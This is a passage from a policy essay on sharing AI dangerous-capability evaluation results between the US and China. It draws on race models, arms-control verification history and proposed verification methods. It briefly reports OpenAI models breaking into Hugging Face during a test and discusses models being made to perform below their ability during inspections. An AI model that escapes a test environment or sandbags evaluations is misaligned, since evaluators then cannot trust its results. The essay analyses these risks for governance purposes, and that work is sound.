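The other layers are easier to tell apart because they add different amounts to a warning. A Chinese developer that knows Heron's score has most of what it needs to decide whether to guard its own model more carefully. The exact prompts would add little to that decision but could help the developer build a more dangerous model. Partial sharing can work without a clean line between safety and capability, as long as sharing some layers improves safety a lot and capability only a little.

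Elicitation methods are the hard case. Suppose the Chinese developer's testers are less skilled than the Americans and wrongly conclude that their model is harmless. Sharing the American methods would correct the mistake but might also make the model better at biology. Withholding them would leave the developer overconfident. Telling it how long the Americans worked and that they gave the model software tools would at least suggest that a quick test isn't enough. That seems a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown how much difference such hints make.

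### What a bare finding is worth

A critic could object that a finding without its methods is useless or even misleading. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), gives some reasons to agree. The institute explains that if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74% to 89%, so a competitor that scores 87 may be no better. A similar calculation for Heron gives a range of about 69% to 81%. Readers also need to know who wrote the questions, how the testers marked the answers, and whether the testers have ties to the developer.

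Differences in method matter even when friendly institutes run harmless tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an openly available model, Llama 3.1, on public questions in subjects such as school mathematics. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the institutes' experts met weekly and recorded their prompts and settings to discuss how these choices affected the results. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later joint exercise on more sensitive subjects, including fraud and cybersecurity. If friendly institutes need this much discussion to compare scores, a rival that receives only a number will struggle to interpret it.

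The objection is much stronger for findings that a model can't do something, because the testers may have failed to elicit the ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for testers, also warns about this problem. A rival told only that Heron had failed would need to know how hard the testers had tried. Even a success can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if the questions were a poor measure of real danger.

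Partial sharing suits these results fairly well. A finding that a model is safe needs more explanation than a finding that it is dangerous, but its details are usually less useful to an attacker, apart from the elicitation methods. The details of a dangerous finding are the most hazardous to share. This supports the experts who wanted developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

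The institute that tested Heron could also send more than a bare finding without handing over the test. The Canadian institute suggests describing how testers wrote and checked a sensitive set of questions, and making up harmless examples of the same type. It also suggests giving the most detail to the developer, less to trusted governments and networks, and the least to the public. For a rival, the useful additions would be the margin of error, the experts' score and a clear definition of the threshold. If both countries had agreed on the definition beforehand, a Chinese official would know what "Heron crossed the threshold" meant, but might still not believe it.

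### Delay and a trusted intermediary

Delay reduces several of these risks, but only if officials choose the right date. Thurnherr's scheme delays sharing until the model's release, which makes sense for protecting a product but less sense for giving a warning. If Heron's developer keeps the model for its own use for a year, a Chinese developer might build a similar model and publish the weights before hearing anything. Heron may never be released if its developer decides that it is too dangerous to sell.

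Officials could instead choose a date to suit each layer. They could reveal a weakness in safeguards once the developer has repaired it, and a threshold finding once Chinese models seem close to the same ability. But to time the second disclosure, American officials would have to estimate Chinese progress, and they might not know about unreleased models.

The other remedy is an intermediary that sees the sensitive material and passes on only a conclusion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines an international AI agency growing out of the network of institutes, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. One proposal he describes would let an auditor check whether chips were secretly training a large model. The auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply would suggest that a chip was busy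 with undeclared work, without revealing anything about the work itself.

This is harder for a capability test because there is no single signal to check. The intermediary would have to run the questions on the model and judge the answers. An intermediary with good testers could vouch for a bare finding, which delay can't do. That would partly meet the objection that such findings can't be interpreted.

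The developer would still want to keep its model secret, and the government would want to keep its test questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that current methods protect the testers' secrets particularly badly. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test questions private during an evaluation. If these become reliable, an intermediary could run American questions on a Chinese model without showing either side the other's material. Until then, the intermediary would have to hold both sides' secrets, which would make it a target for intelligence services.

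The intermediary would also need to be acceptable to both governments. The existing network is a poor candidate because the United States belongs to it and China doesn't. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his country as an "honest broker" between nations on AI and promoted AISI for a leading role. That same week, news broke that Washington had asked for new models to be withheld from AISI. AISI soon regained access, but Beijing had seen that the proposed broker needed American permission to do its work.

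## Whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race safer

When a Chinese developer hears that an American model has crossed a danger threshold, it also learns roughly how far behind it is. It may see no point in rushing if it is far behind, but it may skip its own precautions to get ahead if it is close. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races, several of which cover what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. Their results differ on whether this knowledge makes a disaster more likely, mostly because the models start from different assumptions about how a race works.

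### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

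A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the more skilled team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but when μ is small, a less skilled team can often win by taking fewer precautions.

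The researchers then worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better if it alone changed its safety level, for three situations: teams know no one's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. Sharing test results with a rival moves both sides from the second situation toward the third.

When two teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the equilibrium depends on the leader's advantage, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, e. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the rival would undercut it, and a lower one would add risk with no benefit. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

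When two teams know only their own capabilities, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again capped at 1. Weak teams take more risks because they expect to be behind.

Suppose the enmity is 0.5, the maximum capability is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, whatever its rival is like. If both capabilities are public, its choice depends on the lead:

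| Rival's capability | Lead | Chance of disaster, each knows only its own | Chance of disaster, both public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 if it wants to win. At that point, its rival could win by setting its own safety level just below 0.1, which would be worth about 0.1, but it gets the same value (0.5 × 0.2) by losing. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Disclosure therefore makes a race much more dangerous when it is close and safer when one side is far ahead.

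Nobody knows the gap before disclosing, so the average over all possible pairs of teams matters too. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these averages for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

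Information usually raises the average risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners on safety is likely to help them win. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning anyway, so it gains little by cutting corners. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are closely matched. As the maximum capability grows, closely matched pairs become rare more slowly than pairs in which both teams are weak, so making all capabilities public is more dangerous than having each team know only its own.

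The last row is an exception. Skimping on safety matters a lot there, so nearly all teams that know only their own capabilities take large risks. A team that learns it has a clear lead can be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low.

In every row, most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capabilities. By this reasoning, a developer adds more risk by testing its own model than by telling a rival the result. Few people would conclude that developers should avoid testing, because tests also reveal other information.

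In the model, one unit of capability equals the speed a team would gain by dropping all precautions, so applying it to AI means comparing a lead with the time precautions take. Suppose China is five months behind. If full precautions take two months, the American lead is 2.5 units, and the leader can be completely safe at any level of enmity. If they take a year, the lead is about 0.42 units, and with an enmity of 0.9 the chance of disaster is 54%. The American government's voluntary review takes up to 30 days, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a far more capable model safe.

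### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this setup but allowed for luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. Its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its lead in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. In the limit, as m grows, the state with the higher score always wins and the results match the earlier model.

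States that don't even know their own capabilities are still at least as safe as states that do. But the effect of publishing both states' capabilities now depends on m. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher.

This happens because two states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to how much cutting safety would improve their odds of winning. Both keep cutting if a slight cut would almost guarantee victory, but become careful if it would barely change the odds and mainly add risk. States that know only their own capabilities adjust less, and weak ones keep taking risks in races they would lose anyway. They would stop if disclosure showed them how far behind they were.

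Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with improvements to a technology that people already understand. They conclude that openness helps early in a race and can hurt near the end. Today's language models look more like the late stage, since developers have spent years improving the same basic design. That would favor secrecy between close competitors, such as two American developers. Secrecy matters less between countries if the laggard is too far behind to catch up by skipping a few tests.

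A wide gap can also make a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when a state will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A bitter rival that learns it is far behind might rush an unsafe system into use. Officials who hope to calm Beijing by revealing a large American lead would need to know how hostile Beijing is, as well as how far behind.

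### When rivals can slow down

In the first two models, each side chooses its precautions once and can't react to the other. More recent models let competitors watch each other and adjust. Researchers still largely agree that competition reduces investment in safety, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls a familiar mechanism. But in the newer models, a side that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

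*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Progress by the leading firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and do the same. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

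More transparency can also make a race more dangerous. Suppose each firm has moderate trust that the other is rational and will stop when it should. If news is slow, waiting to see whether the rival has stopped is risky, so both may stop immediately. If news gets somewhat faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation, and they no longer stop early. If news is faster still, stopping first becomes safe again. Fudenberg and Koh found no such reversal when trust was very low, in which case every equilibrium ends in disaster.

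In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can speed up, slow down and restart. The paper assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can improve their AI models. The risk of disaster begins when the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means both firms advance only as fast as safety research does.

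Suppose each firm's new models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half of full speed. A firm that secretly stops pacing itself to safety research gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of danger, cheating becomes worthwhile if models stay hidden long enough, and pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in having outside evaluators work inside companies and report progress before deployment. They wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

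This supports early disclosure more strongly than publishing scores at release. A rival can learn from a released model's score how capable the developer was months ago, but it needs to know whether the developer is speeding up now. Schemes that hold back results until release withhold the information that would help rivals pace each other, which is also the information a developer most wants to keep secret.

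In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They think this could remain stable only if each side could see much of what the other was doing. But test results that reassure a rival could also help it choose which projects to sabotage.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

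The early models assume that only one side wins. But in the current market, several companies sell similar AI systems and a developer can make money from the second-best one, so what the models call enmity should be fairly low between companies. Governments may see the race differently if they expect the first very advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, which seems wiser than assuming it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that nobody wins, because the lead can be stolen or people can lose control of the AI.

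But governments act on what they believe winning is worth, even if they are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Disclosing a small lead to such officials would be dangerous even if coming second would do their country little harm.

The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. That is realistic for an engineered pathogen or an AI that nobody can control, but much less so for a cyberattack on one country's hospitals. A developer whose AI mostly endangers foreigners has less reason to be careful than the models imply.

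The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also doubtful. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a second-best model can do harm if anyone can download it. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to cover this possibility. In that version, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, so each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them, and the overall risk rises.

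Another assumption of these models is that everyone knows capabilities exactly once they are public. In practice, a rival might suspect that a reported score is false or incomplete.

The first two models treat capabilities as fixed, but a disclosure can change them. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower sped up an American program he had been in no hurry to finish. An evaluation result could likewise lead Beijing to spend more on AI, and shared elicitation methods could directly improve a Chinese model. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that spying tends to shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity, both of which raise the risk in race models. Voluntary sharing might also shrink the lead but reduce enmity. In the earlier example, if sharing methods cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.3, enmity would have to fall from 0.5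 to 0.375 to keep the risk at 20%.

### Knowing the danger as well as the rival

*Racing to the Precipice* and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk* examine knowledge of capability and assume that everyone already knows exactly how risky it is to skip precautions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors learn about safety over time, but all at the same pace, which they can't affect. Sharing a dangerous-capability result is different because the rival also learns about the danger. Christiano's case for publishing such results relied on this, since he thought developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions.

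The two-team example can be extended to show what difference this makes. Suppose both teams believe that skipping precautions is half as risky as it really is. The enmity is still 0.5, the maximum capability is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.2. The true chance of disaster is then:

| Lead | Each knows only its own capability and underrates the danger | Both capabilities public, danger underrated | Both capabilities and the true danger public |
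|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 40% | 0% |

When teams underrate the danger, the leader's risk is 77%, compared with 20% when they knew the danger but not each other's capabilities. The risk is higher because weak teams take no precautions and stronger ones cut theirs to stay ahead. Sharing a result that reveals both capability and danger then greatly reduces the risk when the lead is large. When the lead is small, the effects of revealing capability and revealing danger nearly cancel, and the risk rises only from 77% to 80%. In the original example, publishing the capabilities of the same two closely matched teams raised it from 20% to 80%.

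The safest thing to tell a close rival would be how dangerous such models are, without revealing how close the race is. If the teams in the example learned only the danger, the risk would fall from 77% to 20% at every lead. Real test results rarely separate the two completely, but some come close. A rival that has already measured a released model's general ability would learn a good deal about the danger, but little about who is ahead, from news that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. From the same news about an unreleased model, it would learn about both.

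The assumption that teams underestimate the danger by half is made up, and competent developers may estimate it more accurately. The effect can also reverse, because if a test shows that a model is less dangerous than people feared, its developer and its rivals will reasonably take fewer precautions. They will take too few if the testers failed to elicit what the model can do.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms' knowledge of the danger also affects whether they race. When the danger is low, firms race. In a middle range, racing and slowing down can both be stable outcomes, and when the danger is high enough, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. With the profit figures from one of the paper's examples, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on its measure of danger. If a test result convinced both firms that the danger was 0.7 rather than 0.4, slowing down would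 become a stable outcome, though they could still end up racing.

### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American program. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to take atomic research seriously, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American program as a case in which uncertainty about a rival led a government to favor speed over safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay until scientists could do more calculations and tests. Further work showed that this was very unlikely, but he and some colleagues were still worried when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

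The United States learned that Germany had no bomb in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, described the discovery in his memoir *Alsos* (1947). The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test. The project was already under way when the United States learned how far behind Germany was, and by then the government had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan.

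An earlier exchange of information might not have prevented the race, because Germany would also have learned about the American program. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and some of them at first refused to believe it because they had assumed that Germany was ahead. If German leaders had known during the war how much the United States was spending, they might have put far more money into their own project. The United States would have gained by learning about Germany's program without revealing its own, which supports good intelligence gathering much more than it supports sharing.

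### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

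American satellites began returning photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviets actually had four missiles and the Americans about 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the episode as an example of a state taking risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its true capabilities.

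The first part of this seems right. The second is less certain, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1965. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that 450 missiles would be enough but told Kennedy that Congress wouldn't accept fewer than 950. The false estimate had helped create a political demand for missiles that continued after the estimate was corrected.

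Learning the truth also affected the two sides differently. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, showing Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. A year later the world came close to nuclear war over the shorter-range Soviet missiles he had sent to Cuba. Historians disagree about his motives, but many think he sent them partly to make up for his weakness in long-range missiles. If they are right, he behaved much like the hostile laggard in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, who takes more risks when the gap is large.

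The comparison with AI is loose, since the main danger of the missile race was war rather than careless engineering. It also matters that Washington learned the truth from photographs taken by its own satellites, which officials trusted for that reason. Khrushchev had good reason to hide how few missiles he had, and if he had announced the real number in 1960, the Air Force would probably have called it a trick.

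## Whether a rival would believe the results and use them for safety

Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles for years, so Washington would probably not have believed a truthful count. Chinese and American officials have similar grounds to doubt each other's test results. They won't take precautions because of a result they think is false. If they believe it, they may take precautions, but they may also try to develop the same capability.

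### Reasons to misreport

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that states fight costly wars, even when both sides would do better to settle, partly because each state knows more about its own strength than its opponent does and has reasons to misstate it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, it expects to gain 70 from a war and the weaker state expects to gain 10. Both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90. But if the weaker state wrongly thinks the odds are even, it expects to gain 40 from a war. The two states then want at least 110 between them, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

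The stronger state could try to correct the mistake by describing its strength. But a weak state would also claim to be strong to get a better settlement, so the claim alone proves little. The detailed evidence may be too valuable to reveal. One of Fearon's examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's army chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could hardly have persuaded the Russians by showing them its plans, since they would then have prepared for the attack. A government that proved its cyber ability by handing over a working exploit would likewise help its rival prepare a defense.

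An AI power could gain by misreporting its results in either direction. It might overstate what its models can do to deter an attack, attract allies and investors, or convince a rival that catching up is hopeless. It might also exaggerate a danger so that the rival slows down. The Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian suspects Washington of wanting roughly this from AI talks. Or it might understate its abilities to avoid alarming the rival, attracting thieves, or inviting export controls and agreed limits.

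A rival can more easily check a claim that a model has a dangerous capability than a claim that it lacks one. If a developer says its model can take over a corporate network, a skeptic can ask to see it attack a network the developer has never encountered. Nobody can demonstrate an inability so directly, and a test can be run in ways that make a model look weaker than it is. This helps people who want to share warnings, but makes it harder to calm a race by reporting modest scores.

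Fearon notes that a state can make a claim more convincing by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops. Anthropic did something similar when it gave up sales by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview. That is better evidence of danger than a press release, though the publicity presumably made up for some of the lost revenue.

Even a true and convincing result describes one model on one date. If China proved that its best model was harmless in May, American officials would still wonder about the one it was training in June. This resembles Fearon's other main explanation for war, that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain once it grows stronger. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and finds this commitment problem more dangerous.

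### Inspections that reveal too much

A rival that doubts the results could be allowed to inspect, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this often fails because an inspection thorough enough to be convincing also helps the inspecting state in a war. In their model, a host state may arm in secret, and an inspecting state may respond by arming or attacking. An agreement to limit arms spares both of them the losses from competing, but the host will comply only if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains.

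A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an agreement saves the two states 10 in total. Cheating costs the host 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 30, so the host expects to gain 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. But it loses its share of the savings if the weapon works, since everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and the other state detects it.

With spies alone, the inspecting state has a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt. The overall chance of exposure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. Even if the host received all 10 of the savings, it would expect to lose only 3.6 by cheating, so it would cheat. Inspections that raise the detection rate to 60% raise the overall chance of exposure to 68%. The host will then comply for about 7.4 of the savings, which leaves 2.6 for the inspecting state. But if the inspectors learn things worth more than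 2.6 in a conflict, their government does better by breaking the agreement. Less thorough inspections would reveal less, but if the detection rate falls below 37.5%, the host will cheat whatever its share.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to monitor Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold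 War, the superpowers also limited mainly weapons that each could monitor on its own, and accepted inspections only when the inspections revealed little else.

Rivals can test a model for themselves if its weights are published. British and American testers didn't need Moonshot's permission to assess Kimi K3, so they don't have to take the company's word for its abilities. Inspecting a closed model carries more risk for its developer. If Chinese inspectors tested a closed American model with its safeguards off, they could learn how American testers elicit its abilities and where its defenses are weak. A greater danger is that an inspector who managed to copy the weights would have the model itself.

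Inspecting one model also doesn't rule out a better one somewhere else. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers or classified AI programs, and that even a state with no secret program would have to prove that it has none. But Barnett is writing about limits on training, which need more assurance than a warning does. A Chinese developer doesn't need to know about every model in America to act on news that a certain kind of model is dangerous.

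### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were obeying the limit, but they had to agree on a verification system before they could ratify the treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

Seismic stations around the world could easily detect explosions of this size, but there was disagreement about how accurately they could measure them. American officials said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and it was just as likely to register as more than 600. The Soviets therefore could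 not count on measurement error to hide a test that large, although some officials told Congress that the margin of error would let them get away with it.

American estimates of the size of Soviet explosions were also systematically too high. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the ground beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The Americans had noticed the effect in 1965, when a formula based on Nevada put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an American review panel nevertheless corrected the estimates for Soviet tests by only about half as much as the data suggested. The United States used those estimates to accuse the Soviets of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s.

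The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable as it spread, and they could calculate the yield from the wave's speed. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

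The United States and the Soviet Union held the first test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both sides sent scientists to both tests and measured the explosions with their own on-site equipment, according to a paper on the Federation of American Scientists website. In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The CORRTEX result was therefore 11–16% higher, well within the 30% margin that the Americans claimed for it. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic data, very close to the on-site measurements.

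The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because its preferred method had measured an American test as over the limit. The State Department said that the explosion complied with the treaty, and the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the seismic data, which Washington distrusted, also showed compliance. Both governments had now seen that a compliant test near the limit could look like a violation.

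They then wrote detailed verification rules that included on-site measurement, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaty took effect in December, so the Americans never used their new right to measure Soviet weapons tests on site.

A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) praised the "nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, which measures an explosion's size with a cable in a neighboring hole. The cable reveals little about the bomb's design, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe was mild in this experiment.

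It is less clear how much the experiment contributed to the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine think that verification was largely an excuse, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about measurement to put off a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it has to be placed in a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect secret tests. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported a ban, and this is a reason to treat their account with some caution. But they quote a former Pentagon official, an opponent of a ban, who said that people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

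The politics had also changed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the project to the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible, because states that had expected a rival to deceive them become willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification. Good measurements helped governments that already wanted a treaty, but an American or Chinese official who doesn't want limits on AI will find plenty of uncertainty to point to in any test result.

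Washington then refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion and those of five earlier Soviet tests, which Moscow had provided. A Soviet official said his government had no objection to publication, though the American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed on it. Since the Soviets had handed over the data themselves, the American government can't have been keeping it from Americans to hide it from a rival.

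### Ways to check an AI result

Several of the methods that built confidence in nuclear measurements have counterparts in AI, although AI is harder to monitor from abroad. Other countries can detect the seismic waves from a large nuclear explosion even if nobody reports it, but they may not notice when a developer trains a model. They would also have to assess the model's many abilities, instead of a single yield.

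| Method | What it could establish | What it would expose | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a rival's public model | What a released model can do | Nothing about unreleased models | Yes, including Kimi K3 |
| Joint runs on agreed tasks | That both sides get similar scores under the same conditions | The tasks and some elicitation methods | Among friendly institutes, but not publicly between the US and China |
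| Neutral tester | A score that neither rival produced | The model and the tasks, to the tester | Outside testers have worked with American developers, but not publicly for both rivals |
| Sealed record opened later | That nobody has changed the record since a given date | Nothing until someone opens it | Common in cryptography, but no public case between rival governments |

American and Chinese testers could start with a harmless joint run in which each side tests the same openly available model on the same public questions, then compares scores. If one side consistently got higher scores, both would know to adjust for that when reading each other's reports, just as seismologists had to adjust for the rock under Nevada. Friendly institutes did much the same with Llama 3.1.

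For a closed model, the two governments could build a simulated network that neither developer had seen, let the model attack it while both sides watched, and then delete the network. The owner would reveal how far the model got but could keep the weights and most of its software hidden. This is about as close as AI testing comes to measuring a rival's nuclear test with a cable in a neighboring hole. But the owner could still make the model perform below its full ability. Letting the rival's testers elicit the model's capabilities themselves would solve this, but they would keep whatever they learned.

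Combining several different tests can give a more reliable result than using one. In the nuclear case, van der Vink and Paine explain that if n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, their combined result is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). If each method is accurate to within a factor of 2, combining two reduces that factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This works only if the methods' errors are independent. Three AI tests that all rely on the same developer to draw out the model's abilities could all be wrong in the same direction.

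A neutral tester would reduce that dependence. METR and Redwood Research published independent accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face, but they examined an American company with its cooperation. Finding a tester that both governments trust with their secrets is much harder, as Britain's attempt to act as a broker suggests.

Private organizations might start before governments do. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The next year, members of Congress proposed that an American government agency continue the work with 12 stations. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea, even as it complained that seismologists had no data from Soviet soil. An American nonprofit and a Chinese university could compare testing methods on public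 models without waiting for a treaty.

Sealed records rely on a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the file can recalculate the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or create a different file that matches it. An American institute could test a model, send Beijing the fingerprint of the full record, and hand over the record a year later. If the record's fingerprint matched the one sent earlier, Chinese officials would know that the Americans hadn't altered the record in the meantime.

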